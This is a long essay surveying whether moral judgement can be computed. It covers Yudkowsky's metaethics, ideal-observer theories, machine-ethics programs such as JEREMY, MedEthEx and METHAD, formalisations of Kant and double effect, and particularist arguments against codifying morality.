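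Yudkowsky argues that people are like the first calculator, because they would not welcome a change that made them strongly want something easy to get. A commenter objected that ascetics train themselves to want less, and that many people would take a pill that made vegetable juice taste like a milkshake. Another replied that such people change their tastes to serve their final goals, which stay the same. The reply works for the juice, which people might want to enjoy for their health, but it is less clear that every ascetic keeps the same final goals.

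Yudkowsky replies to Ord that "right" names a fixed question, something like "Will this keep people from getting hurt, let them have fun and give them control over their lives?", plus about a thousand other concerns. The question also includes how a person responds to moral arguments, so her opinions can change while the question stays the same. She cannot write the question out, just as a calculator cannot print its own circuit diagram.

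*The Meaning of Right* explains the same idea with functions. A two-place function takes an act and a brain, and returns whatever that brain approves of. A one-place function takes only the act, because the standard is already built in. Suppose a woman swallows a pill that makes her approve of murder:

- two-place: right(murder, her brain after the pill) = yes
- one-place: right(murder) = no

According to Yudkowsky, she was using the one-place function when she called murder wrong before taking the pill. The pill may change what she does, but it does not make murder right.

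This is closer to Ord's summary than the calculators suggest. In the comments, Ord asked about Mary, who values only her own pleasure but would come to value everyone's if she heard certain arguments. Yudkowsky replied that "should", for Mary, refers to where those arguments would lead her, as Ord's summary also implies. The two views differ mainly over altered brains. According to Arbital, what is right for a person depends on the mind she actually has at a particular moment, and stays the same when we imagine her with a different mind. Ord could accommodate this by adding "starting from my mind as it is now" to his summary.

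### Room for error

A procedure can have an output that nobody knows. Long division determines the hundredth decimal digit of 1 ÷ 97, and a class that agreed on the wrong digit would still be wrong. In the same way, everyone can be mistaken about what is right, even though the standard comes from their own minds.

People can get the facts wrong, as the villagers did about the drought. They can also fail to consider an argument that would change their minds, as when a slave-owner has never seriously imagined being a slave. Or they can misunderstand themselves. Arbital describes someone who wants to outlaw green shoes and believes the motive is kindness, but would give up the campaign after seeing how much of it came from bitterness towards people who wear them. In each case, the person's present verdict differs from the one their own procedure would eventually produce.

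Under this theory, the whole starting point, including the ways people respond to arguments, cannot be mistaken. The villagers who would approve of slavery after any amount of reflection are not making an error by their own standard, which on this view is the only standard their word "right" refers to.

### Whose procedure, and which part of it?

People judge actions by following rules, adding up outcomes, asking what would happen if everyone felt free to do the same, and recoiling from acts such as pushing someone off a bridge. These methods can give different answers, so the theory has to specify which of them are part of the function a moral program would have to compute.

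In 2004, Yudkowsky tried to settle such conflicts by appealing to the kind of person someone wishes to be. In his example, Fred decides to kill a man called Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. In fact Fred hates Steve, but he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become a person who hates nobody. If Fred hated less, he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky does not count the killing as part of what Fred really wants.

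This gives the right result for Fred but not for Huckleberry Finn. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is wicked and that a better boy would turn Jim in. If the wish to be better decides the matter, Huck ought to betray Jim. Yudkowsky could reply that, with more knowledge and time to think, Huck would give up the belief and keep the friendship. That is probably true, but the reply has to rest on a prediction about Huck's mind, not on our own knowledge that slavery is wrong.

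Letting the idealised person choose the method of idealisation would make the definition circular. In the discussion with Ord, Yudkowsky pointed out that such a definition "either doesn't halt, or outputs anything". It doesn't halt if the program must finish running before it can find out how to start. If we read the definition as an equation instead, it is like *x* = *x*, which is true of every number. For example, a man brainwashed into cruelty may approve of the brainwashing and so satisfy the definition. Someone therefore has to specify the first steps without appealing to the ideal, and Yudkowsky accepts that this choice is itself a moral judgement that others can challenge.

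In *LessWrong on morality and logic*, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci (2013) doubts that formal algorithms have any place in ethics. A reader replied that an algorithm can express any mapping from states of the world to evaluations. That is true for a finite list of states but not in general, because some functions are uncomputable. The problem with Huck arises before this question, because until someone has specified the procedure, there is no definite mapping for an algorithm to express.

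### Does reflection lead to one answer?

Suppose a student with no view about eating meat hears two arguments, one that pain matters equally whoever feels it, and the other that only beings who can make agreements have moral claims. Either argument would convince her if she heard it first, and would then give her a reason to reject the other. She will therefore condemn eating meat if she hears the argument about pain first, and accept it if she hears the one about agreements first. In both cases she has heard all the arguments. A function has only one output for each input, so "her verdict after hearing all the arguments" does not define a function.

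Yudkowsky recognised this problem and suggested considering all the orders together and looking for what the results have in common. Even ten arguments can come in 3,628,800 orders. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* calls it "spread" when the result is unpredictable and "muddle" when a person's wishes contradict each other. When there is too much of either, the AI should leave the problem open and call a programmer, or shut down safely, rather than guess. This is sensible, but it produces a function that gives no answer to some questions, so for the student it might return a firm verdict on torture but none on meat.

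What counts as an argument also matters. One commenter asked whether a blow with an iron rod would count, since it too can change a person's mind. Most people would exclude the rod and include a new fact, but a moving speech or a frightening film is harder to classify.

Ord raised the further difficulty that a person might approve of changing to a second set of values and, once holding those, approve of changing to a third set that they would have rejected at the start. Yudkowsky called this progress, and remarked that the ancient Greeks might be horrified by parts of our civilisation. But a prison guard who becomes a torturer by small steps may also approve of each step as it comes, so we cannot use approval at every stage to tell progress from corruption.

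*Morality Isn't Logical* (Wei Dai, 2012) argues that moral reasoning has no equivalent of proof. Once mathematicians have checked a proof in a consistent system, they need not worry that someone will prove the opposite. In ethics, a new argument can overturn an old one at any time, and someone thinking about fairness may, for all we know, be moving at random between conclusions. A commenter compared present-day ethics to the mathematics of the Pythagoreans, who quarrelled over whether irrational numbers existed when no one had yet defined numbers exactly. The comparison shows that a confused subject can become exact, but not that ethics will. Dai replied that a correct definition of morality may be very complicated, which would make it hard to recognise.

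Support for slavery declined in many societies, which is some evidence that people's moral views converge as they reflect, though those societies also influenced one another. Nobody has observed what people would think after hearing every argument, so the claim that they would all agree is a guess about human psychology.

### Older ideal observers

Yudkowsky's theory belongs to an older family of theories. Adam Smith thought that we judge our own conduct by imagining how an impartial spectator would see it. In 1952, the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if every ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows all the non-moral facts, imagines them vividly, has no personal stake in the matter, is dispassionate and consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being.

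Firth's observer is the same for everyone, so the villagers and their prisoners would have to answer to one standard. But Firth achieves this partly by defining the observer as impartial, and someone who thinks that parents should favour their own children may ask why an impartial observer should decide what is right. Yudkowsky starts from each person's own concerns, including any special concern for friends and family. This avoids imposing impartiality from outside, but it does not guarantee a common standard. Both approaches face the problem of convergence, because two of Firth's observers might also react differently to the same facts.

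In Peter Railton's 1986 version, the idealised person is an adviser. His example is Lonnie, a dehydrated traveller who wants milk but needs clear fluids. What is good for Lonnie is what a fully informed Lonnie would want for him in his actual condition. This avoids a flaw in Ord's summary, which is based on what I would attempt if I were fully informed. A fully informed person would never need to look at a map, so this implies that a lost hiker should not look at one either. An adviser who knew the way would still tell the hiker to look at the map.

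### Relativist or realist?

Several readers thought that Yudkowsky was a relativist, someone who denies that there is any universal standard for judging moral claims. Arbital classifies the theory as a form of moral realism, because there is a fact about how right an act is and people can be wrong about it. Both readings are partly right, because a given function's output does not depend on anyone's opinion, but which function a speaker means by "right" depends on the speaker's mind.

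The difference matters when minds are very unlike. Yudkowsky often writes about a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. No moral argument would persuade it, and Yudkowsky infers that it is acting on a different function rather than disagreeing with us about what is right. This seems reasonable for a machine that has no use for moral words, but much less plausible for two people who argue about abortion all their lives. The philosopher Richard Chappell objected that if neither would ever change their mind, the theory implies that they were talking about different things, even though they plainly disagreed.

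Yudkowsky replies that humans share most of their psychology, so people who argue are probably asking the same question, and at least one of them has made a mistake. That may be true of most disputes, but his answer to the charge of relativism then depends on whether human reflection converges. If it does not, people who would never agree have different functions, and the relativists are right about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* reports that philosophers have cited disagreement both against realism and in its favour, so disagreement alone cannot settle the matter.

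Realists have another reason to reject the theory. They want the slave-owning villagers to be mistaken by a standard that applies to the villagers too. *By Which It May Be Judged* (Yudkowsky 2012) replies that no such standard is written anywhere in the universe, and that we would not want one. If someone found a stone tablet that commanded us to kill babies, the command would not make killing them right. This is a good argument against a standard written on a tablet, but few realists believe in one. Many think that moral truths are more like truths of arithmetic, and Yudkowsky also compares rightness to the number six, which is nowhere among the apples on a table.

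The comparison with arithmetic does not show which function is the moral one. Pigliucci agrees with Yudkowsky that moral reasoning is largely applied logic, but points out that logic needs premises. A logical function that ranks outcomes by the number of paperclips is as well defined as one that ranks them by human welfare. Pigliucci takes the premises from the needs and nature of social animals like us. That explains why people care about welfare rather than paperclips, but a realist can still ask, as Hume would, why our concerns should determine what is right.

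A programmer who sided with the realists would still have to test the program against considered human judgement, because no other evidence is available. The realist's program would therefore probably look much like Yudkowsky's. The two would differ over the villagers, whom the realist would call wrong even if no argument could persuade them.

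## Can an ethical theory be turned into a working program?

Philosophers disagree about which function a moral program should compute. Since the mid-2000s, researchers in machine ethics have worked around this by choosing one ethical theory, writing it as a program and looking at what the program recommends.

### Adding up pleasure

Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, held that the right act is the one likely to produce the greatest balance of pleasure over displeasure, counting everyone equally. He thought of this as arithmetic, so it was an obvious theory to start with. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes a program called JEREMY that does this calculation.

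The user of JEREMY lists the possible acts and the people each act would affect. For each person, the user picks one of five levels of pleasure, from 2 (very pleasurable) to −2 (very displeasurable), and one of three likelihoods, 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. The program multiplies the two numbers, adds up the results for each act and recommends the act with the highest total.

Take the surgeon who could kill a healthy person and use the organs to save five others. Suppose the user rates survival at 2, death at −2 and every outcome as very likely:

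- kill the one: 5 × (2 × 0.8) − (2 × 0.8) = 6.4
- let the five die: (2 × 0.8) − 5 × (2 × 0.8) = −6.4

JEREMY recommends the killing, which nearly everyone in Mikhail's surveys thought wrong. Anderson and colleagues rejected utilitarianism because of cases like this, but they did not fault the program. They argue that a machine could follow the theory at least as well as a person, since it calculates exactly and impartially. However, the program adds a fault of its own. If a user rates both a ruined holiday and a lost leg as "very displeasurable", it counts two ruined holidays as worse than one lost leg.

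A program could also find out the consequences of its acts for itself. In *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, Stenseke and Balkenius simulated an agent that tries every act available in a situation, records the value of each result and from then on chooses the best. They were mainly interested in how long such methods take. The agent learned to choose the best acts, but only because they had already given every consequence a value, a random whole number between −40 and 40. Trying everything is also sensible only if none of the acts is disastrous, as they point out, so a surgeon could not learn this way.

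### Testing a maxim

Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative tells people to act only on a maxim that they could at the same time will to be a universal law. A maxim is the principle behind an act, including the reasons for it. Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, write a maxim as *C* ⇒ *A*, meaning that the agent takes the conditions *C* as sufficient reason for the act *A*. An agent *a* may act on it only if this holds:

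◇P(*C*(*a*) ∧ *A*(*a*) ∧ ∀*x*(*C*(*x*) ⇒ *A*(*x*)))

In words, *a* can rationally believe (◇) that it is physically possible (P) for *a* to have these reasons and do this act while everyone else with the same reasons does it too. Suppose a customer sees an unguarded watch in a shop and decides to steal it because he wants a new watch and can get away with it. If everyone with those reasons stole, the shop would lock up its watches and he could no longer get away with it, so the maxim fails.

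Hooker and Kim leave it to a human programmer to apply the test. *Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022) describes a system that automates part of this work using the theorem prover Isabelle, a program that derives conclusions from axioms and checks every step. The system uses a logic in which O{A|B} means "A is obligatory in context B", and adds the categorical imperative as an axiom. Given a sentence, Isabelle searches for a proof or for a countermodel, a possible situation in which all the axioms are true and the sentence is false. The tests were sentences that should be true if the system captures Kant's ethics, such as "nobody has a duty both to do something and not to do it". The system did better than two earlier attempts to formalise Kant, and Isabelle can list the facts used in each proof. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) presents another logic for the universal-law test.

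Theorem provers can also find mistakes in philosophy. Alan Gewirth argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must, to be consistent, grant others the same rights to freedom and well-being that they claim for themselves. *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019) encoded this argument for theorem provers, which helped reveal hidden problems in it.

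But a prover can show that stealing the watch is wrong only if its premises include the fact that shops respond to theft. The survey *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) reports that Tom Powers had already identified the need for common-sense reasoning about contradictions in his study of how to program the categorical imperative.

The wording of the maxim is a harder problem. Hooker and Kim imagine an ambulance driver who is late for an appointment with his boss and uses the siren to get through heavy traffic. If his maxim is "use the siren when it is important to be on time, I would otherwise be late and I can get away with it", it fails, because the city would crack down if all drivers did this. But if it mentions the boss and the heavy traffic, it passes, because those circumstances occur together so rarely that nobody would bother to stop the practice. Hooker and Kim therefore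 require the most general maxim that still describes the driver's reasoning. If he would also use the siren to collect his children on time, the boss is not part of his reason. This requirement rules out most excuses, but a driver who would use the siren only for his boss does have the narrow maxim, so his use of the siren passes the test.

### Double effect in formal logic

Kant's test concerns the reasons for an act. The doctrine of double effect, which Mikhail used to explain how people judge trolley cases, also concerns whether the harm is a means or a side effect. The traditional doctrine further requires that the act not be forbidden in itself and that the agent intend only the good effect. In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017), Govindarajulu and Bringsjord presented a version that a machine could apply.

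They wrote the conditions as formulas, with a special symbol for one effect being a means to another. They also added a condition that requires reasoning about what would be true in different circumstances. The program needs a description of the case in the event calculus, a notation for recording which facts hold at each moment and how events change them. It also needs a list of forbidden acts, a value for each effect and the agent's intentions. It then tries to prove that the act meets every condition. They tested the program on simulated trolley problems. The tests show that the formulas work as intended, but not that the doctrine is right.

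The formalisation has stronger and weaker versions, and users can choose whichever suits them. Choosing a version is a moral decision because it involves deciding, for example, whether saving two lives justifies a side effect that kills one person.

### Learning from experts' verdicts

The philosopher W. D. Ross thought that no single principle could cover every case. In 1930, he listed seven duties, including keeping promises, making amends and not harming others, and held that a stronger duty could override any of them. His only advice for resolving conflicts between duties was to use one's judgement. After giving up on JEREMY, Anderson and colleagues tried to derive a procedure for resolving such conflicts from experts' verdicts.

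The program MedEthEx covers dilemmas in which a competent adult has refused a treatment and the doctor must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The user scores both options on three duties, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the greatest satisfaction. In one case, a patient refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs, although he will probably die without it.

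| | Preventing harm | Doing good | Respecting autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | −2 | −2 | +2 |
| Try again | +2 | +2 | −1 |
| Lead of accepting over trying again | −4 | −4 | +3 |

The experts judged that the doctor should accept the patient's decision. They reached the same conclusion for a man who had heard false rumours about a drug that would only have eased his symptoms. But they thought the doctor should try again to persuade a cancer patient who refused chemotherapy because he had convinced himself he didn't have cancer, and a depressed man who refused simple surgery for a disfiguring growth on his face.

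From these four verdicts, a learning program worked out when one act is preferable to another. It looked for conditions that were true of the right act in each case and false of the wrong one, and found four sets:

| Set | Lead on preventing harm | Lead on doing good | Lead on autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | any | at least +3 |
| 2 | at least −1 | at least −3 | at least −1 |
| 3 | at least +1 | any | at least −2 |
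| 4 | any | at least +3 | at least −2 |

An act is preferable if it meets all the conditions in at least one row. Accepting the religious patient's refusal meets those in the first row. Trying again has leads of +4, +4 and −3, and it fails every row because −3 is too low. Under these rules, the doctor should challenge a refusal only if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some harm or sacrifice a large benefit.

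Now suppose that the patient refuses the same antibiotic because of a false rumour. His decision is no longer fully autonomous, so accepting it scores +1 on autonomy instead of +2. Trying again now has leads of +4, +4 and −2, which satisfy the third row, so this one-point change in a single entry reverses the program's advice from accepting the refusal to trying again.

Adding up the scores with a fixed weight for each duty could not give these verdicts. If the weights for harm, doing good and autonomy are *h*, *g* and *a*, all positive, then accepting the religious refusal requires 3*a* > 4(*h* + *g*). Choosing to try again with the cancer patient, where the leads are +2, +2 and −2, requires *h* + *g* > *a*. Together these give 3*a* > 4*a*, which is impossible. Anderson and colleagues chose a method that learns conditions because they thought weights were too crude, and their own cases support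 that view.

The dilemma allows only 18 combinations of scores, and verdicts on four of them were enough to settle the other 14. That is impressive, but the verdicts came from two published ethicists and the ethicist on the project, and Anderson and colleagues do not report asking anyone else to judge the remaining cases.

### METHAD

*Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (Meier, Hein and colleagues, 2022) presents METHAD, a program built to advise on hospital dilemmas beyond refusals, including treatment for children and requests for futile care. Users answer up to 20 questions, such as how much the treatment would extend the patient's life, how likely that is and whether the patient is capable of deciding. The answers feed into a small network with 21 nodes and 54 connections. The nodes work much like the units of other neural networks, but people assigned each one a meaning,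 such as "autonomy". The program keeps each node's value between 0 and 1 and repeats the calculation until the values settle. The output runs from 0, strongly against the treatment, to 1, strongly in favour.

The program set the weights by starting with random guesses, keeping those whose results came closest to the ethicists' answers, and combining and altering them over many generations. The cases came from published collections. If the source gave no preferred answer, the team's own ethicists supplied the one they thought a clinical ethics committee would most likely reach.

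METHAD at first did badly on the kind of case that MedEthEx was built for. When competent patients refused very beneficial treatment, METHAD's output was between 0.3 and 0.6 too high. A simplified version with invented weights shows how this can happen. Suppose the benefit of treatment has a value of 0.95 and a weight of 3, and a competent refusal has a value of 1 and a weight of −2. The total is 2.85 − 2 = 0.85, which a standard S-shaped function turns into 0.70, so the program recommends treating the patient against their will. If the weight of a refusal were −5, the total would be −2.15 and the output 0.10. In most of the training cases, patients wanted the treatments that would help them, so training did little to make the weight of a refusal that strongly negative. The team reduced the error by adding variations of cases in which autonomy was decisive.

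In repeated tests, METHAD trained on two-thirds of the database's 69 cases and judged the rest. It agreed with the ethicists on 92 per cent of the cases it had trained on and 75 per cent of the new ones, or about 17 out of 23. Agreement on new cases was 92 per cent for refusals of treatment but only 60 per cent for futile treatment. It was 27 per cent for mental health, which had just three cases. These figures measure how closely the program imitates ethicists, some of whom had helped to build it.

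The METHAD team left out justice, the last of the four principles commonly used in medical ethics, because there is no agreed theory of how to share out medical resources. *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements* (Coin and Dubljević, 2022) compares METHAD with a rival approach, the ADC model, which bases moral judgements on combined assessments of the agent, the deed and the consequences. METHAD's questions are about the patient and the treatment, so a doctor who recommends an operation for the fee gets the same advice as one who recommends it for the patient's sake.

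### METHAD and a chatbot

A chatbot accepts a case described in ordinary words, so it needs no questionnaire. *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas* (Meier, 2026) compares METHAD with ChatGPT, using a case that other researchers gave the chatbot in 2023. In it, a woman in labour refuses a caesarean section, although a complication puts both her and the baby at risk.

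ChatGPT discussed the same four principles and handled doing good and justice well. But it repeatedly confused what the woman wanted with what was medically advisable. It also implied that overriding her wishes for her own sake was no different from overriding them to protect the baby. Meier considers this a grave mistake, because a competent patient may refuse treatment when she alone would suffer, but the baby's interests might justify intervening. Both programs had trouble with refusals by competent patients, though they work very differently.

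METHAD also gives a doctor a definite recommendation, which ChatGPT did not. ChatGPT offered only arguments, and a chatbot's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer. METHAD gives no argument, but anyone can inspect its weights. Meier would like a tool that gives both a number and a justification. The comparison rests on one conversation with an early chatbot, so it is weak evidence of how current models would do.

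### Who does the moral work?

People have to fill in the form for all of these programs, so a critic might say that people have done the moral work before the program starts. But Anderson and colleagues claim only that a machine can follow utilitarianism if it has "the same data that human beings would need". A judge also has to hear the facts before deciding a case, and the people in Mikhail's surveys read a description of the trolley scenario before they gave a verdict.

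The reply shows that the programs contribute something beyond the scores people enter. Two doctors can agree on every score for the cancer patient and still disagree about whether to try again, and MedEthEx answers that question. The reply is less convincing when a score is itself a moral judgment. A decision counts as fully autonomous only if the patient understands the situation and is free both of outside pressure and of internal constraints such as pain or irrational fears. MedEthEx helps by breaking the scoring into smaller questions. But if a man refuses antibiotics because he is afraid of going to hell, someone has to decide whether he is acting on a religious conviction or an irrational fear. That decision determines whether the score is +2 or +1, and therefore what the doctor should do.

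A dispute between the Andersons and their critics shows how much can depend on such an entry. In an example from the Andersons' later work, a patient declines a medicine that would make him slightly more comfortable, and a machine must decide whether to notify its overseer. The Andersons score notifying at −2 for autonomy and conclude that the machine should not notify. Hooker and Kim reply that notifying does not interfere with anything the patient plans to do, so it does not violate his autonomy. On their principles, the machine should notify because that does more good. The two sides disagree about what respect for autonomy means, and calculating with the scores could not settle that.

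Hooker and Kim say that their method needs human judgement only in matters of fact. But the verdict on the ambulance driver depends on his reasons, and while these may well be a matter of fact, he could easily be wrong about them.

The choice of training cases has a similar effect. Meier and colleagues noticed METHAD's mistake about refusals because they already knew what the answer should be, and they added cases until the program came closer to it. A team that thought doctors should overrule these refusals would have seen no mistake to correct. Medical students also learn from cases their teachers select, but a student can object that the selection is biased.

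People also usually describe the situation for themselves. A nurse may notice that a patient looks at her husband before every answer, and wonder whether the patient's refusal is her own decision. METHAD can take this into account only if the nurse changes an entry. So the objection that these programs do no moral work is wrong, but they do leave out a large and difficult part of it.

### Maxims from language models

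Sanwoolu (2025) proposes that language models could help form the maxims to which Kant's universal-law test is applied. Critics of Kant argue that the test gives no guidance on how to form a maxim that takes account of the details of a situation. Sanwoolu replies that people do this with practical judgement, and that transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, have a mechanism that serves the same function. A transformer interprets each word in light of the others, so it could pick out the morally important facts in a description and form a maxim to test. Sanwoolu does not think this would make the program a moral agent.

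One untested proposal is for a language model to read the story of the ambulance driver and write the maxim, which a theorem prover would then test. But the prover could not check whether the model had chosen the right maxim. If the model included the boss and the traffic in the maxim, the prover could produce a valid proof that using the siren is permissible. Researchers could look for this problem by giving the model the same story with different irrelevant details and checking whether the maxim changes.

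### Revising principles against judgements

If people's judgements shape the inputs anyway, it may be better to collect and examine those judgements openly. In *Computational ethics*, Awad, Levine and colleagues, including both Andersons, Kim, Mikhail and Crockett, propose to do this by adapting reflective equilibrium, a method associated with the philosopher John Rawls. People using this method compare their principles with their judgements about particular cases and revise whichever seems less secure. In the computational version, the principles are written as code or equations, and the judgements come from representative samples of experts and the public.

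The main example is matching kidney donors to patients. An obvious principle is to arrange as many transplants as possible, but that often leaves ties. Suppose two kidneys could go either to patients 1 and 2 or to patients 1 and 3. The program needs another principle to choose between patients 2 and 3. It could give weights to features such as age and health, estimating those weights from people's choices between imaginary patients.

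Suppose the programmers then decide to favour patients in better general health. When they test the program on realistic data, they may find that poor patients rarely get a kidney, because poverty is a cause of ill health. This result might lead people who had approved of the principle to reject it, revealing a concern about poverty that nobody had thought to mention. The programmers would then change the weights and test again.

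The programme allows that the public can be wrong. A German commission on self-driving cars ruled out using age to decide whom to save, but surveys found that most people would spare the young. Awad and colleagues suggest that a program could follow what people would think if they were free of ignorance and bias, which raises the problems of idealisation that Yudkowsky faced. They leave open who should decide when experts and the public disagree.

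This approach makes its inputs clearer than a form with a box for autonomy does. But when a principle conflicts with a judgement, one of them has to change, and the method has no rule for choosing which. Awad and colleagues leave that choice to "collective reflection", so the process of revising the kidney program is not an algorithm, even though every version of the program is.

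## Does moral judgement escape every set of rules?

The people who revise the kidney program rely on judgement, and so does the nurse who notices that a patient keeps looking at her husband. Several philosophers think a programmer could never fully write this judgement down as further rules, because morality is not codifiable. On their view, no finite set of rules that someone could apply without further moral judgement would capture what a good person knows.

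### What a kind person knows

In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) takes kindness as an example. A kind person can tell when a situation calls for kindness, so kindness involves a sort of knowledge. A habit of sparing people's feelings is not enough. Giving a prize to the best essay may upset the child who tried hardest, and a kind teacher has to see that fairness matters more here.

If this knowledge consisted of rules, we could explain each of the teacher's judgements as a deduction from a rule and the facts of the case. McDowell thinks that no adult's moral outlook fits into such rules. However carefully someone drew them up, in some cases "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". The person need not have changed her mind, because the rules never fully expressed her outlook.

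Ranking a person's concerns in advance would not help either. Suppose a woman on her way to a party hears that a friend is in trouble, and goes to comfort him instead. On another evening she might rightly choose the party, perhaps because it is her sister's wedding. McDowell thinks she relies on her ability to see which fact matters most in each situation.

### Reasons that change sides

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of the view, argues that such rules keep failing because a fact that counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing in another, or even count against it. He calls this the holism of reasons, and thinks it applies well beyond ethics. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red, but for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red, it is a reason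 to believe the thing is blue. In ethics, illegality usually counts against an act, but may count in its favour if the act is a protest against a law that intrudes on private life. And though it is considerate to wipe the sweat from someone's brow, Dancy sees no reason to do this for a torturer.

Together, the two accounts suggest this argument:

1. Whether a fact counts for or against an act depends on the other facts of the case.
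2. There is no limit to the other facts that could make this difference.
3. So any finite list of moral principles will give the wrong verdict in some cases.
4. A good judge can get those cases right.
5. So what a good judge knows is not a finite list of principles.

Particularists disagree about how far this undermines moral principles. Dancy allows that some moral principles may be true, but holds that moral thought does not depend on them. In Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory*, Garrett Cullity defends a weaker view, on which some facts can count for an action in one case and against it in another, while others always count the same way. Thériault (2020), in *Particularism and Generalism Revisited*, quotes Margaret Little's remark that the target of particularism "is not generalization, but codification".

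### Skill without rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticised artificial intelligence from the 1960s on, reached a similar conclusion by thinking about skill. With his brother Stuart, he described how learner drivers start with rules, such as changing gear at a certain speed, later go by the sound of the engine as well, and once they are experts just change gear. The brothers also asked a strong chess player, Julio Kaplan, to add up numbers he heard about once a second while playing at five seconds a move. He still held his own against a slightly weaker master, though the sums left him little chance to analyse the position.

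This is good evidence that experts do not consciously work through rules, but they may still follow unconscious ones, such as those Mikhail proposes for moral judgement. Dreyfus went further and argued that a computer, which has to work from explicit instructions, could never match the unspoken knowledge behind human decisions. Chess programs now beat every human player, so a program can match a skill that people exercise without consulting rules.

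### The argument against autonomous weapons

In 2015, the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser used uncodifiability to argue against weapons that choose their own targets. The legal scholar John Danaher sets out their argument on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions:

- An autonomous weapon could exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement were codifiable.
- Moral judgement is not codifiable.
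- So an autonomous weapon cannot exercise moral judgement.

Purves and colleagues object to using autonomous weapons because they believe that whoever fights in a war must be capable of moral judgement. They intend the objection to hold however good the technology becomes. They accept that a machine might make fewer factual and practical mistakes than a soldier. Danaher imagines a soldier who picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time and a machine that does so 5 per cent of the time, and asks whether we should still prefer the soldier. Purves and colleagues' answer relies on a separate objection, that the machine would not act for the right reasons.

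Purves and colleagues focus on defending the claim that moral judgement cannot be reduced to a set of rules, and say much less about why a machine would need such rules. Danaher points out that a programmer could let a machine learn from sample cases, or copy the structure of a human brain, without writing down any moral principles.

The argument also depends on an ambiguity in the word "codify". A trained network's weights and the instructions for using them are a finite set of exact rules, which a clerk with enough paper could apply without any moral judgement of his own. If such rules count as a code, a weapon would need morality to be codifiable, but McDowell and Dancy have not shown that it isn't. Their examples count against principles that people can state, such as "keep your promises". If a code must consist of principles like these, moral judgement may well be uncodifiable, but a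 machine could then exercise it without a code.

McDowell defends the view that moral judgement can't be codified against the objection that someone who judges rationally must treat like cases alike, and must therefore be following a rule. He replies with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil who has been adding 2 reaches 1000 and continues with 1004 and 1008, convinced that he is doing the same as before. His earlier answers did not rule this out, and neither did his saying "I'm adding 2 each time", since he might have meant something else by it. McDowell concludes that the rest of us continue in the same way because we share a sense of what is similar to what, and that it is a mistake to imagine the rule as a mechanism in the mind.

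Whatever the example shows about rules applies to arithmetic as much as to kindness. Adding 2 is computable, so the example cannot show that moral judgement is uncomputable. McDowell does not claim that it does, and he allows that scientists might predict what a person will do from a physiological mechanism.

### A promise made under threat

A program can easily represent a reason that depends on context. Suppose a man wants £100 from Rosa. If she freely promised to pay him, her promise is a reason to pay, and we can give it a strength of 2. If he got the promise by threatening her, it is no reason to pay. If he threatened her but she refused to promise, she also has no moral reason to pay. Let *p* be 1 if she promised and 0 if not, and let *t* be 1 if he threatened her and 0 if not.

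| Promise (*p*) | Threat (*t*) | Strength of the reason to pay | Fixed weights: 2*p* + 0*t* | With an extra term: 2*p* − 2*pt* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Adding up fixed weights cannot work. The second row requires a weight of 2 for the promise and the third a weight of 0 for the threat, so a forced promise still scores 2. Dancy's holism predicts this failure. But adding a single term that multiplies the two facts together gives the right answer in every row. If we think a forced promise is a reason against paying, because paying would reward threats, we can change the term to −3*pt*, which makes the last row's score −1.

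A small neural network can do the same. One unit receives *p* with a weight of 1 and *t* with a weight of −1, and passes on the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The network then doubles the result. Only a promise without a threat gives the unit a positive total, so the outputs are 0, 2, 0 and 0. A learning algorithm could find suitable weights from the four cases, without anyone programming in the rule that threats cancel promises.

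Dancy argues that only the promise counts in favour of Rosa's paying. The absence of a threat is an enabling condition, something that has to hold for the promise to count. He therefore objects to defenders of principles who build exceptions into the reason, so that hers becomes "I promised, and nobody threatened me". The distinction is sensible, and the formula preserves it, because the threat has no weight of its own and appears only where it multiplies the promise.

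Michael Ridge and Sean McKeever point out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) that even if every reason depends on context, exact rules might govern how it does so. They suggest that, for Kant, the fact that an act would make someone happy counts in its favour if the act is consistent with the categorical imperative, and otherwise counts for nothing. Dancy has answered that if holism is true, any such rules would be "cosmic accidents". That might disappoint philosophers who hoped principles would explain morality, but a program could use an accidental regularity as well as any other.

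### Exceptions without end

The argument for uncodifiability therefore needs its second premise, that there is no limit to the facts that could matter. A promise may also fail to bind Rosa because the man lied to her or because she promised to do something wicked. Dancy adds the case of someone who has promised not to keep their next three promises. He sees no obvious point where the list of exceptions must stop, though he allows that people might eventually run out of counter-examples.

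More facts can also restore a verdict that earlier facts overturned. Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, describe someone who hears that an act broke a promise and judges it wrong. She then learns that breaking the promise was necessary to save a life, and decides it was right. Finally, she learns that many more people died as a result, and judges it wrong again.

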